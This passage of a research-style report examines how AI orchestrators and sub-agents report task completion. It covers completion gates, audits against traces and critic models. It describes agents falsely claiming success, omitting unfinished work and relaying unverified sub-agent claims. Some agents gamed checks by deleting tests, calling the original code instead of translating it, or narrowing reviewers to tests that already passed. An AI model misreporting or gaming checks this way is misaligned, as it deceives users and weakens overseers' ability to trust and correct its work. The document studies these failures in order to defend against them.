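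The results for individual models don't settle the question either. Among the Claude models' incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports rose from 65% (103 of 159) when the models worked alone to 88% (75 of 85) when they used sub-agents. The GPT-5.6 models' share could hardly rise, because 173 of their 183 incomplete solo reviews already had misleading reports. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that produced more misleading reports with sub-agents than alone (48 versus 45), even though it left fewer reviews incomplete. Finishing more reviews cannot explain that increase, but a difference of three runs in 100 could easily be chance.

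Delegation also cut explicit false claims in the reports by more than half, but unmentioned gaps became slightly more common. Perhaps an orchestrator that has not opened the files itself is less likely to write that it read them all, though nobody has tested this.

### How a gap disappears

Smyth and colleagues scored the orchestrator's final report, not the sub-agents' messages to it, so their results don't show whether a sub-agent hid a gap or the orchestrator dropped a sub-agent's warning.

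Go back to the payments service with 100 files, and suppose the orchestrator now divides them by topic.

- The billing sub-agent gets 40 files, reads 25, and reports that it read them all and found nothing. The orchestrator repeats this without checking.
- The refunds sub-agent gets 35 files and reports that it searched them for missing permission checks and found none. The orchestrator writes that the refund code has no security flaws, which is a much broader claim.
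- The login sub-agent gets 20 files, reads every one, and truthfully reports no problems.

The orchestrator then tells the user that the team reviewed the whole service. Only one sub-agent made a false statement, but correcting it would not make the final report true, because the refunds sub-agent never claimed to have read its files in full and no sub-agent received the remaining five files.

To state the condition exactly, let *F* be the set of all files, *Aᵢ* the files assigned to sub-agent *i*, and *Rᵢ* the files it read. "Everything was reviewed" is true only if

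R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ = F

where ∪ joins the sets together. A truthful sub-agent can confirm that it read its own share, *Rᵢ* = *Aᵢ*. It usually can't confirm that the shares add up to *F*, because it doesn't see the other agents' instructions. The orchestrator can check that part by comparing its assignments with the list of files, without trusting anyone's report.

A merged claim is also less likely to be true than any of the claims it combines. If ten sub-agents each have a 90% chance of finishing their share, and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten finish is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An orchestrator that finds each report fairly convincing should still doubt the claim that all the work is finished.

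The orchestrators in SwarmBench were weakest at merging results. Gao and colleagues found that performance dropped most on tasks that required combining many partial results into one long survey or table. The orchestrators had no tools of their own, so they could not open a source when in doubt.

### What summaries leave out

A sub-agent's report already leaves out much of the detail before the orchestrator starts writing. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with their logs in 5,115 sessions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to only 9.4% of the actions. Some omission is unavoidable in a summary, but few of the claims that remained were about work left undone. Of all claims, 62.7% were about something the agent had done, 32.0% were about an outcome, and only 5.3% were about something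 it had not done. If sub-agents' reports to an orchestrator are similar, the orchestrator receives few statements about undone work and can easily omit them.

A report can also easily leave out the limits of a test. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that assured its user that a program "should start normally", although the agent's test had not covered the program's actual services. An orchestrator that received only this assurance could not tell how narrow the test had been, and would pass the error on to the user even if it quoted the agent exactly.

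Some evidence suggests that losses occur generally when agents pass information to each other. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured a loss at handoff for all six models it tested, from two providers, though its agents handed work to a successor rather than reporting to an orchestrator. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that losses occur because the sender has to put what it knows into text, the receiver has to reconstruct the meaning, and standard designs include no step for checking that the receiver's understanding matches the sender's. This argument is theoretical and does not estimate how much is lost.

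When the orchestrator is an ordinary program, it may not interpret the report at all. In a schematic example from *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), the program treats a job as complete once the agent declares it complete. The status is therefore still only a self-report, as A2A's "completed" can be.

### Problems the orchestrator never hears about

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, examined sub-agents' messages directly, using questions with short factual answers. They asked four models from 2025 for the release years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates, the growth rates of countries and the launch years of products. In one setup, a single agent searched the web. In the others, an orchestrator without a search tool could send questions to sub-agents and received only their final answers.

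When websites blocked an agent from opening a page, single agents still answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% for orchestrators that had to delegate and 52% for those that could choose whether to. A single agent sees that it has been blocked and can try another site, whereas an orchestrator finds out only if the sub-agent mentions it. In one run, an orchestrator told a sub-agent to get growth figures from the World Bank's website, which blocked automated access. The sub-agent didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed in the same way.

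Unreported failures probably explain only part of the difference. The pages that blocked access varied between setups, so the affected questions may have differed in difficulty. Delegation also lowered accuracy more generally, from 75% to about 65% on facts too recent for the models to have learned in training. When Stojanovska and colleagues told sub-agents to report failed retrievals, the gains were limited.

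Some of the errors began with the orchestrator's instruction. A user asked when Abby Jimenez's 2026 novel *The Night We Met* came out, but the orchestrator asked a sub-agent about Lord Huron's song of the same title. The sub-agent correctly answered 2015. Checking its report against its trace would have revealed nothing wrong, because it had answered the question it received.

Another orchestrator asked a sub-agent about a film called *The Calamity Club*, although the user meant a 2026 novel. The novel appeared in the sub-agent's search results three times, but the sub-agent guessed 1913, and the orchestrator gave the user that year as its final answer.

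### Whether orchestrators notice

The orchestrators in *Lost in Delegation* rarely disputed the answers they received. They challenged 2.6% of answers about older facts and 3.2% of answers about recent ones, and sent out 6.6% and 8.6% of the questions again, respectively. A low rate is not a problem when the answers are right, and some of the challenges were mistaken. In one case, a sub-agent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* appeared in 2016, but the orchestrator concluded, "Subagent is wrong," because it had no search tool and could only compare the answer with its memory, which gave 2022.

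More recent models don't seem to check much either. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents built on models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol worked for different people or organizations. It found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, though some agents repeated calculations. One lead agent, responsible for writing the final document, cited "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the four, relying instead on text that another agent had quoted.

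A lead agent may still come across evidence against a report. In one contract negotiation, a specialist agent reported "Approved and filed", but its lead could find no approval record in the expected place. Noticing such a conflict doesn't ensure that an agent responds sensibly. A shopping agent saw that a merchant's claim of an 18-day wait for new stock contradicted a warehouse list showing units available, and it gave up on the purchase anyway.

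Reports of a gap can also be false. One lead said that nobody had provided an expert's report, although another agent had it and the lead had never asked. In larger teams, leads also more often submitted their work before the others had replied. An orchestrator that believes every such admission would therefore reject or repeat some work unnecessarily.

Shekkizhar and colleagues caution that their partly automated analysis may have missed some failures, and they make no claims about how often each kind occurs. Each agent in their study kept private files that the others could not open, which probably made checking harder than it is for an orchestrator and sub-agents that share a folder.

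An orchestrator can ignore a second opinion and act on a response that another sub-agent has contradicted. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, a safety benchmark by Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), orchestrators did this in 72.0% of cases on average. This figure comes from a safety test and may not match the rate in everyday work.

Some orchestrators are much better than others at dealing with errors. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 and earlier on 679 tasks. It scored how well each model detected and recovered from sub-agents' errors, penalizing both missed errors and false alarms. DeepSeek-R1 scored 25 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 97. Every model scored between 58 and 70 on a separate measure of understanding and using sub-agents' outputs without inventing anything, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 66. So an orchestrator that handles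 errors well can still misrepresent correct work. The error score doesn't distinguish obvious failures, such as an error message, from confident false reports, which are presumably harder to catch.

Anthropic has seen signs of unchecked relaying in one of its own models, Claude Opus 5. While preparing the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic asked another model, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a near-final draft of the alignment section with internal discussions and records. Mythos 5 noted that the draft did not cover how Opus 5 behaves as an orchestrator, and that internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested it "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Anthropic published the review, called it "broadly reasonable", and said it planned to include multi-agent settings in future assessments. It did not publish the measurements, so the card supports the claim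 that Opus 5 sometimes does this but does not indicate how often.

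## Deciding completion by checking the result

When a sub-agent's work produces something, such as a copied file or a program that runs, an orchestrator can check it instead of relying on the sub-agent's report. A completion gate makes this check compulsory by not counting the work as done until a test outside the agent succeeds. Gates can stop most false claims about the condition they test, but it is harder to find a condition that captures what the user wanted.

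A status field cannot replace a check of the result, since the agent often fills it in itself. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish a task. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome. Advani also studied customer-service agents, which falsely claimed success in 45% of their failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks. On telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the outcome, the figure was 3%. The customer's check may explain the difference, but so might other features of the tasks, since only telecom had such a check.

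### One file copy, step by step

Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, tested gates on Onedata, a live data service that connects independent storage sites. One task was to copy a file to another site, say site B, and confirm that it had arrived. The service can accept a copy request at once, but the data takes time to travel, and a request that names the wrong place moves nothing. The gate works in five steps:

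1. Before the agent gets the task, an operator (a person or a program) sets the condition, the start time, the deadline, who is responsible, and how to recover from a failure. Here the condition is that site B holds as many bytes as the original file, and the deadline is 30 seconds.
2. The agent does the work and reports on it.
3. Meanwhile, a separate program reads the number of bytes at site B every three seconds. It runs outside the agent's session, can't change anything, and doesn't use the agent's report as evidence.
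4. The program gives a verdict of fulfilled, violated or not determined.
5. If the verdict is "fulfilled", the gate releases the agent's report. Otherwise it starts a recovery, and if recovery fails too, it ends the task as unverified.

The definitions of the verdicts use the deadline *D* and a function *P*(*t*), which equals 1 if the reading at time *t* meets the condition and 0 otherwise.

- Fulfilled: *P*(*t*) = 1 for at least one reading with *t* ≤ *D*.
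- Violated: the program could read the state, but no reading up to *D* met the condition.
- Not determined: the program got too little readable data to decide.

A failed reading never counts in the agent's favor. If the file arrives after 31 seconds, the first attempt stays marked "violated", although the record can also show that a later check succeeded.

Recovery depends on what went wrong. Some models gave site B's display name where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the call and its health indicators stayed green, but no data moved. The gate then restarts the agent with the correct identifier and a new 30-second window. If the agent made a valid request and the data is slow, the gate waits and keeps checking. If both problems occur, it restarts the agent and then waits. If the cause is unclear, it escalates the problem and checks once more. The gate starts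 no new recovery after three cycles or 120 seconds.

Developers can add checks like this to existing products. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can run a developer's own program, known as a hook, at set moments, including when a sub-agent finishes and when a task is marked completed. Anthropic's course page *hooks as approval gates* describes a hook that blocks a release until it finds a release manager's recorded approval.

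### Five ways to decide whether the work is done

Orzechowski and colleagues first ran the tasks without enforcing the gate. Seven models each attempted the copy task eight times under normal conditions, for 56 trials. The file reached the right site by the deadline in 33 trials and did not in the other 23. A second task, deleting a file from every site, also had 56 trials, of which 16 failed. The researchers then applied five acceptance rules to the records of both tasks.

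| Acceptance rule | False passes among 23 failed copies | False alarms among 33 successful copies | False passes among 16 failed deletions |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| The agent reports completion | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| No call fails and no health alarm sounds | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| A model approves the transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One reading of the state, when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Repeated readings until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

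The last rule has no errors because its verdicts define which trials succeeded, so its zeros don't show that it is a good test. The other rows show how far each source of evidence that is easier to obtain departs from those verdicts.

On the copying task, agents reported success in 21 of the 23 failed trials, so relying on their reports gave a false-pass rate of 91%. In 20 of those 21 trials the agent had looked at something first, so carelessness about checking explains little of the error. Six times it found nothing at the target and reported success anyway. Five times it took the successful submission of the transfer job as proof of arrival, and four times it mistook the total size of the parent folder for the size of the file. In 19 of the 23 failed trials the file never arrived while the researchers were watching, so the deadline was not the main problem. There were also nine false alarms,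 in which the file had arrived but the agent never reported completion.

Health monitoring can show that the service is working even when the file has not arrived. The researchers showed this by delaying the transfer by 35 seconds in another 56 trials, so no copy could meet the 30-second deadline. Calls still succeeded, and the monitoring rule passed 47 of the trials.

The transcript judge, Claude Sonnet 5, could read the agent's trace but not the state of the service. It accepted no failed copies under normal conditions, but it accepted fewer than half of the successful ones. It approved none of the 56 deletion trials, so all 40 successful deletions counted as false alarms. In 44 of the 56 trials, it gave no definite verdict.

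A single reading of the state was almost perfect for copying but poor for deletion, where it wrongly passed nine of the 16 failures. A deletion is complete only when the file's path is gone and no site still holds any of its bytes. Presumably a file can look deleted before every site has removed its bytes. A single reading that works for one kind of task may therefore not work for another.

### When the gate has the final say

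The researchers then ran new trials in which the gate could withhold the agent's report and start a recovery. In 56 copying trials under normal conditions, every file eventually arrived, although the first attempt failed in 29 trials. In 56 trials with the added delay, every first attempt missed the deadline, 53 then recovered, and three ended as unverified. The gate admitted 109 of the 112 tasks, and later readings contradicted none of those 109. The true rate of contradictions could still be as high as 3.4%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. All 50 eligible deletion trials also ended in a verified result.

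The gate accepts a task as complete only after the separate program confirms that the condition holds, so the absence of contradictions mainly shows that the condition stayed true afterward. The recoveries are more informative. Waiting alone could have completed at most 40 of the 56 normal trials, because waiting cannot complete a task if the agent never made the necessary request.

For the two models with direct billing data, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the gate added 5% to 17% to model costs. The checking program itself used only about a third of one processor core with 100 tasks open at once.

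A developer might instead tell the agent the condition and ask it to check for itself. Orzechowski and colleagues tried this in a separate comparison with 56 trials per group. Agents told the exact target, condition and deadline failed eight times, while agents given the ordinary instruction failed 23 times. The informed agents never sent the file to the wrong place, which the others did ten times. But they still reported six of their eight failures as complete, while the others reported all 23 of theirs as complete.

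Letting an agent control when a session ends can also cut off unfinished work. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, a 2026 study of progress reports, agents had to include a status marker in their replies. A missing marker ended 62 of 336 sessions, and a premature "completed" marker ended another eight. 114 sessions ended correctly, compared with 164 when the surrounding software decided when to stop. Agents in the marker version also received extra reporting instructions, so the stopping rule may not account for the whole difference.

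### Retrying without checking

Automatic retries can make false reports more common if nothing checks the result. Huang, Ru and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns*, tested this in three small systems: one that updates business records, one that delivers shared files to two recipients, and one that publishes maps. They ran each system through 12 scenarios, most with a deliberate fault, and switched two groups of safeguards on and off. "Checks" test the content, for example whether a published map is a real image. "Execution controls" handle retries, the order of steps and protection against duplicate actions.

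Each cell below gives the number of scenarios that ended in a correct completion, a justified refusal or stop, and a false success. In a false success, the system claimed completion but the result failed an outside test. In the remaining scenarios, the system failed and did not claim completion.

| System | Neither safeguard | Checks only | Execution controls only | Both |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
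| Business records | 2 / 0 / 8 | 4 / 2 / 6 | 6 / 0 / 4 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Shared files | 2 / 0 / 5 | 2 / 4 / 2 | 7 / 0 / 5 | 7 / 4 / 1 |
| Maps | 1 / 0 / 8 | 1 / 3 / 1 | 2 / 0 / 10 | 8 / 3 / 1 |

In the map system, execution controls alone raised false successes from eight to ten. In two scenarios, the publishing step failed temporarily and the map was also unusable. Without retries, the system stopped at the failed step and did not report success. With retries, it got past that step and reported success without checking the map. Checks alone cut false successes to one but completed only one map, because the system could detect faults but not repair them. The system needed both safeguards to complete eight maps.

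In these runs, the researchers scripted the agents' actions, including the wrong ones, rather than using a language model. They also chose faults that the safeguards ought to handle. All ten variants of each scenario gave the same outcome, so the table is useful for comparing designs but not for estimating how often real agents would fail.

Retries did not increase false reports of completion in a test with real models, though such reports remained common. *RUIBench* (2026) tested coding agents that controlled robots and found that 82.1% of Claude Code's failed attempts and 70.9% of Codex's ended in a claim of completion. In one comparison, telling the agent which individual actions had failed reduced the share of failed attempts reported as complete from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries reduced it to 75.0% but did not help the robots complete more tasks. An agent can carry out every movement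 correctly and still leave the object in the wrong place.

Retries carry another risk when an action has effects outside the system. A refund may go through even though the agent receives a timeout, and a second attempt would then pay the customer twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a simple remedy, which is to check whether the intended result already exists before trying again.

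### The fault table of a translation system

Gates can also be placed between the agents of a team. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Reboot, a system that translates interpreters from C to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Interpreters are programs that run code written in other languages. In Reboot, a manager agent directs a translator, a validator that runs tests, and a reviewer that reads the code. The system starts from a stripped-down interpreter that can do little more than print text, and restores features in stages. The work has to pass the tests and the review at each stage.

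After every attempt, the translator reports one of five statuses. The manager can't know from the status alone whether it is true, so Wang and colleagues worked out a response for each combination of report and reality:

| Translator reports | If the report is true | If the report is false | If the same report keeps coming without progress |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Blocked | Manager suggests a next step | Manager suggests a next step | Manager tries another suggestion or escalates |
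| More work needed | Translator continues | Manager suggests a change of approach | Manager tries another suggestion or escalates |
| Done | Validator and reviewer confirm, and the stage ends | Validator or reviewer finds the fault, and the manager sends the work back | Manager escalates |
| Infeasible | Manager escalates | Manager escalates | |
| Error or crash | Manager resumes or restarts the agent, or escalates | | |

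Only a report of "done" triggers the full check, because a false "done" would let bad work into the next stage. A false "blocked" wastes time, but a suggestion and another attempt can often fix it. "Infeasible" always leads to escalation, since accepting it could mean changing what the user asked for.

An ordinary program enforces the order of the steps and rejects any request from the manager to finish a stage before the tests and the review. The manager typically escalates after five to ten rounds without progress. Another agent handles routine escalations and resolved 96 of the 125 that arose across six translations. The other 29 went to a person, who spent about five minutes on each.

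In one of those cases, a translator declared it infeasible to remove the remaining unsafe code. The person overruled it and suggested another approach. The translator then repeatedly reported "done" while the reviewer kept finding unsafe code, until the manager noticed the loop and asked for help again.

Reboot translated all six interpreters, the largest of which had about 23,000 lines of C. Each translation cost $460 to $1,780 and passed every test the system had received.

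### A gate guarantees only its stated condition

Wang and colleagues had also written tests that they kept hidden from Reboot. All six translations had met their gate's standard for completion, but they passed only 62% to 92% of the hidden tests, so each still contained errors. The largest program passed all 83 of its given tests but only 125 of the 203 hidden ones.

Other conditions have the same gap. Counting bytes, for example, doesn't show that site B received the right bytes. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, 33 of the 113 runs that passed a basic validity check still broke a requirement serious enough to cap their score. Huang and colleagues' systems each still had one false success with both safeguards, because the trusted evidence in that scenario was wrong. The map system, for instance, accepted a good image of the wrong place.

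Developers can strengthen the completion condition. Comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents, would catch a file with the right size but the wrong data. Hidden tests check whether a program works beyond the examples its author could see. Both methods need extra work or access, and neither covers everything. A narrow guarantee is still useful if the user knows its limits. For example, telling the user that the program passes these 83 tests is accurate and helpful, but telling them that the translation is correct would be false.

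Agents can also get around a stated condition. One of Reboot's validators removed 21 tests when it should have updated them. In an experiment without the gradual stages, a translator called the original C version of the largest program instead of translating it. Anthropic's course page suggests a hook that stops an agent from editing test files while it fixes a bug, which would block the simplest workaround, changing the tests. Orzechowski and colleagues designed their gate for agents that make mistakes and did not test it against agents that try to evade it.

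### Work without a cheap condition

Research, judgment and design seldom produce a number that a program can compare. To address this, Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", or delegating a task only if someone can verify its outcome precisely. According to the summary in *DelegateEval* (2026), if a subtask is too subjective or complex for that, the delegator keeps splitting it until tests, proofs or another suitable method can establish completion. Tomašev and colleagues would also reserve some parts for people.

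Reboot's stages are a practical example of splitting work this way. On the five programs that Reboot could also translate in one piece, the staged versions passed 6 to 20 percentage points more of the hidden tests. Software suits this approach because each stage is a program that runs.

A security review is harder to check by its result. If Cedar reports a flaw in file 73 of the payments service, the orchestrator can ask for a test that triggers it, and the gate can run that test. If Ash reports that it found nothing, the gate has no test to run. A developer could plant a few known flaws and reject any review that misses them, much as OverclaimBench did to measure its agents. That would catch some poor reviews, but a reviewer that found every planted flaw could still miss a real one.

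Another option is to have a separate model do the checking, with no condition written in advance. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *StateAct*, built such a gate for a team of agents that operates desktop software. When the main agent declares a task finished, a fresh agent inspects the saved files and application data. It knows the user's instruction but not the main agent's account of the work. In one case it found that a calendar contained only eight of the 14 events that the user wanted. Of 108 tasks, 105 reached the gate, with these final verdicts:

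| | Fully correct | Not fully correct |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Gate passes the work | 28 | 68 |
| Gate rejects the work | 1 | 8 |

The false-alarm rate was 3%, but the false-pass rate was 89%. Most of the faulty results were in the right place and format but contained a wrong value, and the checker had no correct answer to compare them with. It read the same sources in the same way as the main agent, so it tended to repeat the main agent's mistake. The table leaves out faults that the gate caught and the main agent then repaired, so the 89% rate somewhat understates the gate's usefulness. Without the gate, the share of fully correct tasks fell from 26.9% to 23.1%. That is a difference of about four tasks and could be partly due to chance.

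*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to coding agents. Its "completion gate" sends the same agent back to review its own work, so it isn't an outside check. The paper compared this with a critic, a cheaper model that starts afresh, runs its own tests and returns its findings to the agent.

On a set of command-line tasks, the self-checks raised the share of solved tasks by an average of 0.7 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the design, and the critics raised it by 5.9 to 9.5. Critics added 13% to 25% to the cost, while the self-checks that rejected the agent's first claim of completion added 60% to 76%. In one task, an agent's program passed all of the agent's own tests. The critic then tried a subtraction with a negative result, and the output contained a minus sign, which the required format did not allow. The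 agent fixed the error and passed the task.

Critics also helped with design. Human raters compared games, 3D displays and other visual work without knowing which version a critic had reviewed, and they preferred the reviewed version by a margin of 13 to 24 percentage points. But even with the best critic, agents left more than a third of the command-line tasks unsolved, so that critic's approval would be weak proof of completion. A critic is probably more useful for helping an agent repair faults.

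### From one agent to a team

The five-rule comparison used one agent at a time, so it doesn't measure how often an orchestrator would accept a sub-agent's false report. The checking method is easy to use with several agents, because a program that counts bytes at site B gets the same number whether one agent or ten did the copying. An orchestrator could set a separate condition for each part of a job and start the next part only after the previous part's condition is met.

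The whole job still needs its own completion condition, because three sub-agents can each meet theirs while no sub-agent covers the five files that the orchestrator did not assign. Deadlines are also harder to set when one part cannot start until another has recovered from a failure, and Orzechowski and colleagues leave that problem unsolved.

A completion gate is also weaker if the orchestrator can influence it. In the experiment without gradual stages, Reboot's manager first gave up on the largest program. When the researchers removed its option to quit and tried again, the manager told the validator and the reviewer to check only the tests that already passed. The program that enforced the order of steps didn't reject this, because every required step still happened in order. A second manager, which the system had started to double-check the result, did the same. The final translation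 passed 50 of the 83 given tests. To prevent this, a developer would have to set the required tests and the passing standard where the manager can't change them.

Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, describe a team in which no worker can approve its own work. A worker submits a claim with supporting evidence, and a verifier that can't alter the work applies the rule

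Accept = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φ₁₁

where ∧ means "and", so all 11 conditions must hold. Among other things, the claim must match the current goal and describe the work as done instead of partly done, the evidence must be strong enough, someone must be responsible for the task, and no known obstacle may remain. If any condition fails or is unclear, the system withholds completion. It marks the claim as "blocked" if the worker can still fix the problem, "failed" if it can't, and "skipped" if the system has not yet decided what to do next.

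Many of these conditions concern records of the work, and the worker can supply some of the evidence. The gate can therefore check the records strictly and still accept a false claim supported by convincing documents.

Nguyen and Tran report that 1,791 of 1,800 checks with a known outcome (99.5%) ended in success, but they warn against reading this as a success rate for tasks. One task can go through several checks, and nearly all of the recorded checks came from synthetic or other non-production runs. Only 17 came from production use, and the gate blocked eight of those. The study does not establish whether those blocks were correct, and it does not compare the same team with and without a gate.

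## Checking reports against the record of what the agent did

When a sub-agent reports that it read a folder and found nothing wrong, a completion gate has little to test. The trace can often show whether the agent read the folder. An auditor who compares the report with the trace is checking the report's accuracy rather than the quality of the work, so they should pass an honest account of a failed job and reject a false account even if the job succeeded.

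### From "they all pass" to a verdict

The auditor can be a person, a program or another model. The procedure has three steps:

1. Split the report into claims that the record could confirm or refute. "I fixed the refund bug and ran the tests" contains three: the agent changed the code, the change fixed the bug, and the agent ran the tests.
2. For each claim, find the tool calls and results that bear on it.
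3. Mark the claim as supported, as contradicted (the record shows otherwise), or as unsupported (the claim goes further than the record does).

Yang and colleagues labeled their sample of real work reports in much the same way, grouping the last two outcomes as "unfaithful". They also had a fourth outcome, leaving a claim unresolved if the evidence needed to judge it was missing. Without it, missing log entries would count against the agent.

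Suppose a sub-agent has to fix a bug in the refund code of the payments service. It reports, "I ran the tests and they all pass." Its trace ends like this:

| Step | Action | Result |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 14 | Edits the refund code | Saved |
| 15 | Runs the full set of tests | 212 passed, 0 failed |
| 16 | Edits the refund code again, to handle partial refunds | Saved |
| 17 | Sends its report | |

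Step 15 supports "I ran the tests." But "they all pass" is in the present tense, and the orchestrator will take it to be about the code it is receiving. The tests ran on a version that no longer exists. Nothing in the trace shows a failure either, so the claim is unsupported rather than contradicted. For a passing run to support it, the order has to be

time of the test run > time of the last edit

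where an edit is any change to the tests or the code they cover. In a team, that edit may be in another sub-agent's trace, so the auditor needs all the traces on one timeline. Running the tests again would show whether the code works now, but the agent still had no basis for its claim when it made it.

Small differences in the trace change the verdict on "they all pass":

| What the trace shows after the last edit | Verdict |
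| :- | :- |
| A full test run with no failures | Supported |
| A full test run with two failures | Contradicted |
| A run of the refund tests only | Unsupported |
| A full run, with the output filtered so that the result is missing | Unsupported |
| A test command whose output the log failed to save | Unresolved |

In Yang and colleagues' study, an agent ran a code checker, kept only the output lines containing "Checked", and reported "All clean." The line it kept showed that the checker had gone through 236 files, but not whether it had found any errors. A later check found one.

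Agents also sometimes support their reports with evidence about the wrong version of their work. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. In Yang and colleagues' data, another agent pushed a fix and described the live service as "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the previous version, and the new one had not started.

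Old results can cause harm when another agent acts on them. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) gave coding models test reports from earlier versions of a program as if they described the current one. One program correctly encoded text by shifting each letter four places, but an earlier version had shifted letters by 12. After reading the old report, the smaller of two models changed the shift back to 12 in all five runs.

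Checking other claims requires a count over the whole trace, like the one in OverclaimBench. In one security audit from that benchmark, Claude Fable 5 wrote that it had read the service's full source code, but Smyth and colleagues found that its trace contained text from only 41 of the 100 files.

Simple checks of the code can also help. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) checked ten fixes reported by agents in a live multi-agent system by looking for the code each report named and the place that used it. Four failed this check. Ten cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but an orchestrator could run the same check on every reported fix.

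Checking claims one by one can't catch what a report leaves out. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let coding agents hand a blocked task to a person by filing a ticket. The tickets almost always named the obstacle, but 35.7% gave only a partial account of the agent's progress and of what it had verified. An auditor therefore also has to check whether the report accounts for each part of the assignment.

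### An automated auditor

Yang and colleagues automated the procedure in a tool called FaithDetector, which they built with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives the complete report and the trace up to that point, but nothing that came later, such as a complaint from the user. It looks for the kinds of error listed in their taxonomy of false claims. For each claim it returns a verdict, the relevant excerpts and a reason.

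As a baseline, the same model received the same reports and traces and was asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It could search the traces but had no taxonomy or set answer format.

Both methods ran on 419 reports from the random sample. Yang and colleagues scored them on the 2,356 claims that human annotators had been able to settle. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of claims:

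| | Unfaithful claims flagged | Unfaithful claims missed | Faithful claims flagged | Faithful claims not flagged |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| FaithDetector | 421 | 63 | 42 | 1,830 |
| Baseline | 289 | 195 | 78 | 1,794 |

The headline measure is macro-F1, which combines two kinds of error. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 421 of 463, or 90.9%. Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that set off an alarm, here 421 of 484, or 87.0%. The F1 score is

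F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which gives 88.9% for unfaithful claims. The same calculation for faithful claims gives 97.2%, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 93.06%. The baseline scored 80.42%, about 13 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.7 to 15.5 points for the difference.

Giving the two groups equal weight matters because most claims were faithful. A detector that labeled every claim faithful would be right 79% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 44%.

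FaithDetector still missed 13% of the unfaithful claims, or about one missed claim for every six or seven reports. If sub-agents' reports are similar, an orchestrator that collected 20 of them would receive about three unfaithful claims that FaithDetector had not flagged. About 9% of its alarms were false. In one case, an agent said that installing a package had generated a file. The annotators accepted the claim because the file had been absent before and the installation normally creates it. FaithDetector rejected it because the agent had not looked for the file afterward.

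FaithDetector raised a more useful alarm when the agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll" but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. The baseline did not flag the mismatch.

These scores exclude claims that the record could not settle. They also don't show how much the taxonomy helped, because FaithDetector had a more structured procedure as well. Yang and colleagues do not report what FaithDetector costs to run. A strong model has to work through a long trace for every report, so the cost is probably considerable for an orchestrator with hundreds of sub-agents. Yang and colleagues recommend using the tool to support human review, and warn that agents trained against its verdicts might learn to evade it.

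### Following a claim back to its evidence

A person who doesn't want to rely on another model's verdict needs a quick way to find the relevant part of a long trace. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, present a tool that turns a session into a graph for this purpose. The graph has three layers:

- Trace records are the messages, tool calls and results, which an ordinary program copies from the agent's transcript.
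- Evidence nodes join each tool call to its result, or represent an object such as a changed file or a plot.
- Workflow nodes group the evidence into phases of the work, such as inspecting, executing, validating and making a claim.

Labeled links connect the nodes. A command "uses" one file and "produces" another, a change is "checked by" a test, and a result "supports" a claim. In the refund example, a reviewer could start at "they all pass", follow the link back to step 15, and see that no test checked the edit in step 16.

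In one of two demonstrations, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analyzing networks. Its first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handled missing data, added a safeguard, and tested it separately. The final report mentioned one passing run, but the graph showed which run covered which behavior.

Only the bottom layer of the graph is a direct copy of the record. A model decides how to group the records and which links to draw, so a "supports" link can be wrong. Kim and colleagues keep the original records available in the same interface for that reason. They did not measure how often the links were correct, or whether reviewers with the graph caught more false claims than reviewers without it.

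### How confident endings sway a judge

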